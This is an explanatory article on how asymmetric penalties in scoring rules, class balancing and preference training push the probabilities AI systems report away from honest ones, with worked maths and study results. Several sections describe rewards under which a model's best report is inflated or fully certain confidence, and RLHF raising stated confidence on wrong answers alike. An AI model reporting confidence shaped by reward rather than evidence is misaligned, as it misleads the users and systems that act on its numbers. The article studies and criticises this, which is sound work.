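# How asymmetric penalties during training skew the probabilities AI systems report

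## What a reported probability is and how its accuracy is measured

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can report how likely their answers are to be right. A user can ask for the capital of Australia, or whether a bill will pass by June, and also ask for the probability that the answer is correct, which the model will write out as a number. People use these numbers to decide what to check, and automated systems use them to decide whether to act or to stop and ask. Training shapes the numbers, because developers reward some outputs and penalise others. Penalising confident mistakes more or less heavily than needless caution can push the reported probability away from the one the evidence supports.

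Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to a hundred claims about company accounts, and sixty of the claims are true. A reader who checks only claims below 80% confidence would check none of them and accept forty errors, instead of the ten that 90% confidence implies. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case from a test of how well several models spot errors in text. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna gave at least 90% confidence to 65% of its decisions, but only 77% of those decisions were right.

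The gpt-6-luna figures come from probabilities that the software interface returned for two fixed labels, error or no error, not from probabilities the model wrote in a sentence. The distinction matters because "a model's probability" can mean at least three quantities, and their values can differ for the same answer.

### Three numbers called a model's probability

Stated confidence is the probability a model writes out in its reply. A typical prompt asks for a best guess and the chance, from 0 to 1, that the guess is right. The model writes this number as text, and writing habits affect it. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked models to guess people's age at death and say how sure they were; four of the six chat models gave only rounded numbers. Words are even less precise than numbers. In the human studies that Ulmer, Lorson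 and colleagues (2025) survey in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, "possible" covers probabilities from 17% to 89%.

A second number comes from the probabilities a language model computes as it writes. The model builds a reply from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact string. Researchers often take the geometric mean instead, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. But the probability of producing a string is not the probability that it is true, and it depends heavily on the text that comes before. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the preceding text, using five models and four sets of questions. After a bare question, the average token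 score was 0.149, and it fell below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, the average was 0.732, and the score was above accuracy in all 20. So the same model giving the same answers can look underconfident or overconfident depending on the text that precedes them. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a model that reasons in writing before it answers has usually settled on its answer during the reasoning, which inflates the probability of the answer's tokens.

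Agreement among repeated samples provides another kind of probability. If a model answers the same question twenty times, with some randomness in the sampling, the share of replies that give the most common answer can serve as a probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a refinement called semantic entropy, which first groups replies by meaning, so that "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra" count together. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that agreement is a coarse measure, since five samples allow only steps of 20 percentage points. More seriously, a model that has picked up a common misconception may repeat it every time. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on factual questions. The predictions tracked accuracy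 on questions close to the training data, but in other domains they tracked how concentrated the model's answers were, whether or not those answers were right.

Training can affect any of these numbers, but *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) stresses that users see only the text. The reported probability they act on is therefore the stated confidence.

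### Too much certainty, or a lean towards one outcome

Overconfidence means too much certainty in one's own answer, whatever the answer is, and underconfidence means too little. One-sided skew is a shift towards a particular outcome, such as rain or a loan default, whatever the evidence. People easily mistake skew for overconfidence or underconfidence, and vice versa, because they look identical on some forecasts.

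If the true chance of rain is 20% on one day and 80% on another, the odds of rain are 1 to 4 and 4 to 1. An overconfident forecaster might square these odds, giving 1 to 16 and 16 to 1, and report about 6% and 94%. A forecaster who leans towards rain might multiply them by four, giving 4 to 4 and 16 to 1, and report 50% and 94%. The two forecasts match on the wetter day, but on the drier day the overconfident forecaster's is too low and the other's is too high.

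Medical statisticians measure the two faults separately. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe a calibration slope and a calibration intercept. The slope is below 1 when predicted risks are too extreme and above 1 when they are too moderate. The intercept is negative when predicted risks are too high overall. The forecaster who squares the odds has a slope of one half, and the one who multiplies them by four has a slope of 1 and an intercept of about −1.4. A model can have both faults. One heart disease model that Van Calster and colleagues discuss, built at 18 centres and tested on patients in Innsbruck, had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63.

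Language models show skew as well as overconfidence. On one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, finding claims that a source document does not support, the models pplx and gpt-6-sol had almost the same balanced accuracy, about 82.6%. But pplx missed 31.5% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the supported ones, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. *OptimismBench* (2026), a test of whether models favour happy outcomes over unhappy ones, compared eleven pairs of models before and after post-training, the stages of training that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. The effect of post-training differed by model family, shrinking the skew in all five Qwen pairs and increasing optimism in all four Llama pairs.

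A measure of overconfidence, based on the forecaster's confidence in its own answer, can miss skew entirely. When the true chance of rain is 80%, the rain-leaning forecaster reports 94%, so it is overconfident. When the true chance is 5%, it reports about 17%. That is 83% confidence in a dry day that is in fact 95% likely, so it is underconfident. The two errors may cancel in an average over enough days of both kinds.

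### Measuring calibration

A set of probabilities is calibrated if claims given 70% come true about 70% of the time, claims given 90% come true about 90% of the time, and so on. Calibration is a property of many claims together, because a single answer is only right or wrong. These ten invented answers are enough to show the arithmetic, but a real test needs hundreds.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Result |
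|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right |
| 2 | 90% | right |
| 3 | 90% | right |
| 4 | 90% | wrong |
| 5 | 90% | wrong |
| 6 | 30% | right |
| 7 | 30% | right |
| 8 | 30% | wrong |
| 9 | 30% | wrong |
| 10 | 30% | wrong |

The model is not calibrated. It is right on 60% of the answers to which it assigns a 90% probability, and on 40% of those to which it assigns 30%.

Calibration bias is accuracy minus average stated confidence. Accuracy here is 50% and average confidence is 60%, so the bias is −10 percentage points. A negative bias means overconfidence. Some researchers, including Michael and colleagues, subtract accuracy from confidence instead, which reverses the sign.

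Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, drops the sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in each:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

For the table, ECE is 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.3| = 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. This is twice the size of the calibration bias because the model is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, and these errors partly cancel in the calibration bias but not in ECE. However, ECE doesn't show the direction of the errors, so an overconfident model and an underconfident one could both have an ECE of 0.20. That is a serious gap when studying which way a penalty pushes reported probabilities. ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bins.

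The sign of the bias varies in practice. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), a small company audit, tested several models on 102 chart-reading items each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 97.8% confidence and 84.3% accuracy, a bias of −13.5 points. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 89.3% confidence and 97.1% accuracy, a bias of +7.8. The items were variants of only 34 questions, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the two models clearly erred in opposite directions. The bias also varies with difficulty. Michael and colleagues tested eleven somewhat older models and found average confidence of 88% against 79% accuracy. On the hardest lifespan questions, the models averaged 34.2% confidence where the true chance was 9.6%, while on easy science questions nearly all of them were underconfident.

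### Calibrated and useless

If every number in the table were replaced with 50%, the model would be perfectly calibrated, with a bias of zero and an ECE of zero, because half the answers are right. But the numbers wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Similarly, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. Both report the base rate, the overall frequency of an outcome, which requires no knowledge of the particular case.

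Reporting 50% for every answer does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of this ability is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The original table has 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 9, the two tie in 12, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 4, so AUROC is (9 + 6) ÷ 25 = 0.60. With 50% everywhere it is 0.5, the same as chance. However, AUROC does not detect whether confidences are too high or too low overall. Subtracting twenty points from every confidence leaves it unchanged, because it depends only on their order.

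An experiment from August 2026 shows that forecasts can be badly calibrated and still rank problems fairly well. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve, then had it try to solve them. On the 87 that survived an audit, its average forecast was 61.7%, and it solved nine, or 10.3%. ECE was 0.513, almost exactly the size of the calibration bias, because the model was overconfident in every bin. But AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 3 of the 8 problems it had rated in the eighties, compared with 2 of the 42 it had rated in the fifties. A mathematician could therefore use the forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but not to estimate the chance of solving them. Nine successes are a small sample, and selection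 may account for part of the gap between forecasts and results, because choosing problems for their high estimates favours estimates that are too high.

Even with a fairly good AUROC, many wrong answers get confidence scores similar to those of right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that AUROC on factual questions is usually between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation, with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers also meant withholding 52% of the right ones.

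### Where the penalties enter

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a vast body of text. The penalty is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Confident misses are therefore penalized heavily, but the log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest probability gives the lowest expected penalty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe models at this stage as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. However, the loss is computed from token probabilities and doesn't measure whether claims stated with "I am 90% sure" are correct nine times in ten.

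In preference training, which comes later, people compare pairs of replies and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If the raters prefer confident wording, hedging lowers a reply's score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report as showing a loss of calibration at this stage.

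In mathematics and programming, software can often check the answer, and developers use reinforcement learning with a simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Damani and colleagues observe that a model then gets the same reward for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, and no more for admitting ignorance than for making a mistake.

The last penalty arises outside training, when developers and customers choose among models by benchmark score. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. For its leaderboard on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test, Scale AI computes a calibration error from each model's stated confidence but ranks the models by accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the published reports for nine recent models.

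What such penalties do to a stated number depends on which number earns the most. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, write a reward as two functions of the stated confidence c: f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. If the model's real chance of being right is p, its expected reward is

p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c)

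and the best report is the c that makes this largest. For a forecast of rain the same formula holds, with "it rains" in place of "the answer is right". An honest report is c = p. The mathematical question is which asymmetries between f and g move the best report away from p, how far, and in which direction. Whether models trained under those rewards actually end up at the best report is a separate question, and only experiments can answer it.

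## Which penalties make an honest probability the best report

The simplest penalty that favours honesty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Let p be the probability a forecaster believes and q the probability it reports. The event can be rain, or it can be that a model's answer is right, in which case q is the stated confidence. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not, so the expected penalty is

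p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Differentiating with respect to q gives the slope:

−2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q = 2(q − p)

The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the expected penalty is lowest at q = p. Multiplying out the expected penalty gives p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is the penalty due to uncertainty, which no report can avoid, and the second is the penalty added by misreporting. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.25 if they report 90%.

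The logarithmic score is the log loss of pretraining applied to two outcomes. The penalty is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. The slope of the expected penalty is

−p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) ÷ (q(1 − q))

Since q(1 − q) is positive, the slope again changes sign at q = p. The two scores differ most near certainty. If an event assigned a 100% probability doesn't happen, the Brier penalty is 1 and the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

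Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper when no other report does as well as the honest one. Brier proposed the squared penalty in 1950. Gneiting and Raftery trace the logarithmic score and the general idea of propriety to Good's work of 1952, and the term itself to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave the first general description of all strictly proper rules in 1956, for events with finitely many outcomes, and Savage made them a foundation for the theory of subjective probability in 1971.

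Savage's description has a simple geometry. Count scores as rewards, and let G(p) be the expected reward for honestly reporting a belief p. If a forecaster always reports q, its expected reward rises or falls along a straight line as its belief varies:

G(q) + (p − q)G′(q)

This line touches the curve G at the point q. If G is convex, meaning that it bends upwards, it never falls below any of its tangents, so no other report has a higher expected score than the honest one. Gneiting and Raftery also prove the converse, that every proper rule comes from a convex curve. For the Brier score, the curve is −p(1 − p).

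The derivative also gives a quick test for the general reward, which pays f(q) if the event happens and g(q) if it does not. Raising q slightly gains f′(q) in one case and loses −g′(q) in the other. For the honest report to be best at every belief, the ratio of gain to loss at q = p must equal the odds against the event:

f′(p) ÷ −g′(p) = (1 − p) ÷ p

If a system believes a claim is 80% likely, 80% can be its best report only if raising the report slightly would gain a quarter as much when the claim is true as it would lose when the claim is false. The Brier score meets this condition, with a gain of 0.4 and a loss of 1.6 per unit of reported probability. Many natural-looking penalties don't meet it.

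### Multiplying the penalty for one outcome

Suppose a weather service decides that underestimating the chance of rain on a wet day is w times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount on a dry one, and multiplies the Brier penalty on wet days by w. The expected penalty becomes wp(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², and its slope is zero where wp(1 − q) = (1 − p)q. Solving for q gives

q = wp ÷ (wp + 1 − p)

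The logarithmic score leads to the same equation. In terms of odds, q/(1 − q) = w × p/(1 − p), so the best report multiplies the odds of rain by w. With a belief of 20% and w = 5, odds of 1 to 4 become 5 to 4, and the best report is 56%.

The result holds for every proper rule. Dividing the expected penalty by wp + 1 − p does not change which q is best, because the divisor does not depend on q. The division gives the expected penalty of a forecaster who believes the probability is wp/(wp + 1 − p). Under a proper rule, that forecaster's best report is their honest belief, so the best q is wp/(wp + 1 − p).

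| Belief | Best report, w = 5 | Best report, w = 1/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 36% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 56% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 83% | 17% |
| 80% | 95% | 44% |
| 90% | 98% | 64% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 95% |

The shift is largest in the middle of the scale. With w = 5, it peaks at a belief of 31%, where the best report is 69%. Near 0% and 100% the shift is only a few percentage points, although the reported odds are still five times the believed odds.

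This skew is purely one-sided. The calibration slope stays at 1, the calibration intercept becomes −ln w, and AUROC does not change.

When a model reports its confidence in an answer, the event is that the answer is right. A developer who multiplies the penalty on wrong answers by five sets w to 1/5, which lowers the best report for a 90% belief to 64%. The model should then look underconfident on every answer. Multiplying the penalty on right answers by five instead, which punishes needless doubt more, raises the best report for a 50% belief to 83%.

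Gneiting and Ranjan proved that any proper scoring rule becomes improper when its score is multiplied by a weight that varies with the outcome. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) starts from this proof and describes an extreme case, in which forecasts are judged only on the occasions when a disaster happened. All other occasions then have a weight of zero, so the best report is always a 100% chance of disaster.

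The weighting can also be hard to see. Meteorologists often report skill scores, which divide a forecast's penalty by that of a reference forecast, such as the long-run frequency of rain. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. If the reference forecast is 20%, its Brier penalty is 0.64 on a wet day and 0.04 on a dry one. Dividing by these penalties makes the same error count sixteen times as much on a dry day as on a wet one, so a forecaster who believes 20% and is scored on a single forecast does best to report 1.5%. In practice, meteorologists take the ratio of average penalties over many days, and the gain from misreporting shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

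### Class weighting and resampling

Machine learning practitioners have long multiplied penalties in this way, mostly without intending to change any probability. When few patients in a dataset have a disease, a classifier can be right most of the time by calling everyone healthy. A common remedy is to give the rare cases more weight, either directly or by balancing the training data. Oversampling duplicates rare cases, undersampling discards common ones, and SMOTE creates synthetic rare cases by interpolating between real ones. If there are w healthy patients for every sick one, counting each sick patient w times balances the data, and it adds as much to the total penalty as multiplying that patient's penalty by w.

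van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested these methods on the diagnosis of ovarian cancer. Their training data covered 2,695 women with tumours, 518 of them malignant, which makes 4.2 benign tumours for each malignant one. The odds formula predicts a calibration intercept of −ln 4.2, or −1.44. Without balancing, the two versions of their model had intercepts of 0.05 and 0.06 on new patients. After balancing, the intercepts ranged from −1.32 to −1.50. AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 throughout.

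Their simulations also fit the formula. When events occur in 30%, 10% and 1% of cases, the formula gives intercepts of −0.85, −2.2 and −4.6, and the median intercepts they report after balancing are −0.7, −2.1 and −4.5, or lower. At the 1% event rate, balancing turns an honest probability of 1% into about 50%.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, extended the test to ten real clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and many kinds of model. They asked the developers of several published models to retrain them on balanced data and change nothing else. AUROC barely moved, and the median Brier score worsened by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. For three of their logistic regression models, the formula predicts the calibration intercepts closely:

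| Condition | Patients without it per patient with it | Formula (−ln w) | Original data | Oversampling | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.9 | −0.62 | 0.03 | −0.61 | −0.63 |
| Elevated ketones | 3.6 | −1.29 | −0.09 | −1.32 | −1.38 |
| Coronary artery disease | 8.0 | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.08 | −2.12 |

When the predicted event is the common one, balancing skews the probabilities the other way, as expected. For sepsis patients, 92.6% of whom lived, balancing made the predicted chances of survival far too low. The intercepts were 2.53 and 2.54, and the formula gives 2.53.

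Flexible models do not always follow the formula. For deaths in intensive care within 48 hours, the formula predicts an intercept of −3.03. A gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, had an intercept of −3.16 after undersampling but −0.91 after oversampling. This may be because such a model can fit the duplicated patients almost perfectly. The penalties for those patients are then close to zero, so multiplying them by twenty makes little difference.

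Balancing catches more of the rare cases. In the ovarian cancer study, when doctors acted on risks above 50%, the unbalanced model found about 30% of the cancers and the balanced models found 69% to 75%, with more false alarms. But van den Goorbergh and colleagues got similar results by keeping the unbalanced model and acting on risks above 19.2%. This works because, by the formula, an inflated report exceeds 50% exactly when the honest belief exceeds 1/(1 + w), which is 19.2% for w = 4.2. Lowering the threshold gives the same decisions and keeps the probability usable for someone who weighs missed cancers and false alarms differently. At thresholds of 30% or more, the inflated probabilities led to so many unnecessary interventions that treating no one would have been better.

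### Penalties that are linear in the report

Multiplying one penalty moves the best report a predictable distance, and anyone who knows w can undo the shift. A linear penalty does worse damage, because the best report no longer varies with the belief except at a single point. Suppose a reward pays a × q for a right answer and −b × q for a wrong one. The expected reward is

q × (ap − b(1 − p))

If the bracket is positive, each extra point of confidence adds the same amount to the expected score, so the best report is 100%. If it is negative, the best report is 0%. The best report switches from 0% to 100% at p = b/(a + b). Gneiting and Raftery note that linear scores have an "intuitive appeal" despite being improper, and new ones continue to appear.

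*SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to judge whether a source document supports a claim, and to write out its evidence, reasoning and confidence. Most of the reward is for the evidence and reasoning. A term meant to calibrate the confidence adds 0.15 times the stated confidence if the verdict is right and subtracts 0.10 times the stated confidence if it is wrong. No other part of the reward depends on how high the confidence is, so this term alone determines which confidence is best to report.

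The best report becomes 100% once the model's probability that its verdict is right exceeds 0.10/(0.15 + 0.10), or 40%. At a probability of 70%, for example, the expected reward is 0.0525 for reporting 70% and 0.075 for reporting 100%. A model that picks the likelier of the two verdicts, supported or not supported, always gives it a probability of at least 50%, so its best report is 100% on every claim.

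Yuan and colleagues explain the asymmetry by arguing that in safety-critical use, a confident error does more harm than a confident success does good. Yet their reward for confidence in a right verdict is larger than their penalty for confidence in a wrong one. Swapping the two numbers would raise the switching point to 60%, but the best report would still be either 0% or 100%.

It is unclear whether training actually drove the confidence to 100%. In one example, a model's confidence in the same correct verdict rose, as expected, from 0.7 before reinforcement learning to 0.92 after it. But one example is weak evidence, and Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy and the quality of the written output, not calibration. The term is also small, at most 0.15 in a reward that can reach 1.28, so it may have had little influence in a short training run.

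The second formula comes from an appendix to Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. After an experiment in rewarding a model for agreeing with users' mistakes, Sahoo suggests guarding against inflated confidence with a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the model's probability for its chosen option and the outcome, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The expected penalty is

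p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p)

This is again linear in q. Above a belief of 50% the best report is 100%, and below it the best report is 0%. At a belief of 70%, the average penalty is 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so the proposed guard would itself reward inflated confidence. Sahoo argues for the penalty because it is smallest when the confidence matches the outcome exactly. That is also true of the Brier score, and it concerns a forecaster who already knows the outcome. Squaring the difference would fix the formula. At the same 70% belief, the average penalty would then be 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Sahoo did not test the proposal.

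Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, put the square in. They ask a model for a confidence from 0 to 100 and read off the probability it gives to writing each of those numbers. The training penalty is the average Brier penalty over the numbers the model might write:

Σ (probability of writing i) × (outcome − i/100)²

This penalty is linear in the probabilities of writing each number, so the best policy always writes the same number. That extreme is harmless here because the number is the one closest to the true chance of being right, such as 67% for a chance of 0.667. This requires a penalty that curves with the number the reader sees, as this one does.

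### Proper rules as mixtures of decisions

In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, Schervish (1989) showed how to build the Brier score, the logarithmic score, and every other proper rule from simple decisions.

A fruit grower will protect an orchard if the reported chance of frost is above some threshold t. Needless protection costs t, and an unprotected frost costs 1 − t. If the forecaster believes the chance of frost is p, protecting costs (1 − p)t on average and doing nothing costs p(1 − t). Protecting is cheaper exactly when p is above t, so an honest report leads to the right decision.

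Now suppose that the report will serve many growers, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, and charge the forecaster for all their losses. If frost comes, every grower with a threshold above q is caught unprepared. If it does not, every grower with a threshold below q has protected for nothing. The total losses are

frost: ∫ from q to 1 of (1 − t) dt = (1 − q)²/2

no frost: ∫ from 0 to q of t dt = q²/2

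These are half the Brier penalties. Weighting each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), which emphasises growers whose thresholds are near 0 or 1, gives the logarithmic score's penalties, −ln q and −ln(1 − q).

The construction shows why misreporting cannot improve a forecaster's expected score. A forecaster who believes 70% but reports 90% changes the decisions only of growers with thresholds between 70% and 90%. Those growers act, but at a probability of 70% they should have done nothing. The philosopher Levinstein explains that someone who does not know which decisions lie ahead can value a probability by the average loss it would lead to, and that this average is a proper score.

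Schervish's theorem also includes the converse, that under mild conditions every proper rule is such a mixture. The rule is strictly proper only if every interval of thresholds has some weight. If all the weight is at 50%, the forecaster is penalized only for being on the wrong side of 50%. Honesty is still a best report, but a forecaster who believes 70% can say 51% or 99% with no extra penalty. Moving weight between low and high thresholds can make a rule asymmetric while keeping it strictly proper.

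When one error is a fixed number of times worse than the other, that ratio should therefore set the threshold for acting and leave the reported probability unchanged. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues point out that a doctor who treats patients above a 10% risk accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. Likewise, a grower who considers an unprotected frost five times as bad as needless protection should protect the orchard whenever the chance of frost is above one in six. If the chance is 20%, the grower should protect the orchard, but the forecaster should still report 20%, not 56%.

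### What propriety takes for granted

The derivations assume that the forecaster has a belief p and can report it. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) objects that proper rules guarantee honest forecasting only in the rare case where the forecaster knows the true distribution. This seems too strong for a yes-or-no event. A forecaster who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 60% or 80% does best to report 70%, because the expected score of any report depends only on the average of the two chances.

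The objection has more force when the forecaster cannot report its best estimate, because strictly proper rules can then favour different reports. As the previous section noted, some chat models write only rounded confidences. Suppose a model can say only 90% or 100%, and its real chance of being right is 99%. The Brier score favours 100%, which is closer to 99%, while the logarithmic score favours 90%, because being wrong after reporting 100% incurs an infinite penalty.

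A language model also has to learn how likely its answers are to be right. A proper rule rewards a model for telling its right answers from its wrong ones but does not give it the ability to do so. If a model is right 60% of the time and cannot tell which answers are right, its best report is 60% for every answer.

A correct incentive also does not ensure that training reaches the best report. Li and colleagues used the same rule to train three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions that need several steps of reasoning, then measured expected calibration error on held-out questions of the same kind. The error fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model and from 0.68 to 0.10 for a Ministral model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for a Qwen model.

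The derivations also assume that the forecaster wants the best average score. A prize can break this assumption even when it is based on a proper scoring rule. Suppose a contest rewards anyone whose Brier penalty on a single question is below 0.05. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% and reports 70% cannot win, because the penalty will be 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Reporting 80% wins if the event happens, which the forecaster believes has a 70% chance.

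Finally, the whole reward has to be proper, not just the part meant to measure calibration. If training combines a Brier penalty with a bonus of b × q for reporting a higher probability q, the slope of the expected reward is −2(q − p) + b, and the best report is p + b/2 instead of the honest probability p. With b = 0.2, the best report is ten percentage points too high for every honest probability up to 90%. Human raters who prefer confident replies can add such a bonus even if no one writes it into the formula.

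## Training on human preferences and the cost of hedging

Raters who compare two replies do not usually grade confidence. But if they pick the reply that sounds more confident slightly more often than the hedged one, training can turn that slight preference into a strong one. The size of this effect depends on how the developer fits the reward model and then trains the language model against it.

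### From a rater's choice to a model's odds

The standard assumption about raters, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. In this model, the chance that a rater chooses reply A over reply B depends only on the gap d between their rewards:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d))

The gap d is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 means a 95% chance. If raters choose a direct answer over a hedged version of it 55% of the time, the gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.2.

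The developer fits the rewards with the logarithmic score, which is proper, so the reward model gets its best expected score by predicting how often raters actually pick a reply. But it predicts whether a rater will pick the reply, not whether the reply is true, so truth affects the reward only as far as raters can recognise it and care about it.

Next comes the language model itself, which researchers call the policy. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes this step as raising the reward subject to a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which is usually the language model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is a strength b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Suppose only two replies are possible. The starting model writes A with probability x₀, the trained model writes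 it with probability x, and A earns d more than B. Apart from a constant, training then maximises

xd − b × [x ln(x/x₀) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − x₀))]

The slope with respect to x is zero where d equals b times the change in the log odds of A. Taking exponentials gives

x/(1 − x) = exp(d/b) × x₀/(1 − x₀)

A reward gap of d therefore multiplies the odds between the two replies by exp(d/b). If the starting model writes A 60% of the time, d is 1 and b is 0.5, the odds of A rise from 1.5 to 11.1, and the split goes from 60/40 to about 92/8. Halving b to 0.25 makes the split about 99/1.

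Together, the two steps amplify a slight preference. Since d is the log of the raters' odds, exp(d/b) is those odds raised to the power 1/b. With b = 0.1, a 55/45 preference among raters for unhedged answers multiplies the model's odds of giving one by 7.4. A model that hedged half the time before training would then hedge 12% of the time.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a DPO model defines an implicit reward equal to b times the log of the ratio between a reply's new probability and its old one. Rearranging that definition gives the odds formula again.

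The formula describes where training would end if it reached its optimum. Real runs usually stop earlier, so exp(d/b) is better read as the direction and limit of training's effect than as a forecast of the result.

### Sharper answers and a price on doubt

The two replies in the formula can differ in many ways, and two quite different routes to overconfidence follow from that.

Suppose the responses differ in their answers. On some set of questions, the starting model gives its favourite answer 60% of the time, and that answer is right 60% of the time. If the reward model scores the favourite 1 point higher whether or not it is right, then with b = 0.5 the trained model will give it 92% of the time, but that answer is still right only 60% of the time. This general sharpening makes the answer probabilities overconfident, even though nobody rewarded certain-sounding language. In the simplest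 case, the reward rises in proportion to the log of the starting probability. Training then multiplies all the log odds by one constant, and a correction called temperature scaling can reverse this by dividing them by the same constant.

Now suppose the replies give the same answer and differ only in stated confidence. A model that writes "70%", "80%" and "90%" equally often has an average stated confidence of 80%. If every extra ten points of confidence earns 0.5 more reward, and b is again 0.5, training multiplies the odds of each number relative to the one below it by e. The model then writes the three numbers 9%, 24% and 67% of the time, and its average rises to 86%. This reward penalizes hedging and raises stated confidence on right and wrong answers alike. A researcher who measured only the probabilities of the answers would miss the increase.

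Calibration that worsens during training could come from either route. To isolate the penalty for hedging, an experiment has to hold the answer fixed and vary only how confidently it is expressed. To show that the penalty matters in practice, researchers also have to train otherwise similar models with and without it.

### Calibration that worsened for unknown reasons

The early evidence is mostly about answer probabilities. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's large pretrained models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the lettered options of multiple-choice questions. After RLHF, a version of these models looked badly miscalibrated, but the researchers largely repaired its calibration on three evaluations by applying the same temperature, 2.5, to all of them. That temperature would turn a 92/8 split into about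 73/27.

The fact that a simple temperature adjustment can repair the calibration suggests that training sharpened the model's predictions in general. Kadavath and colleagues explain it the same way: reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards the behaviour that earns the most reward. They called the test a quick experiment and warned that heavier training might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix. The experiment did not test hedging language.

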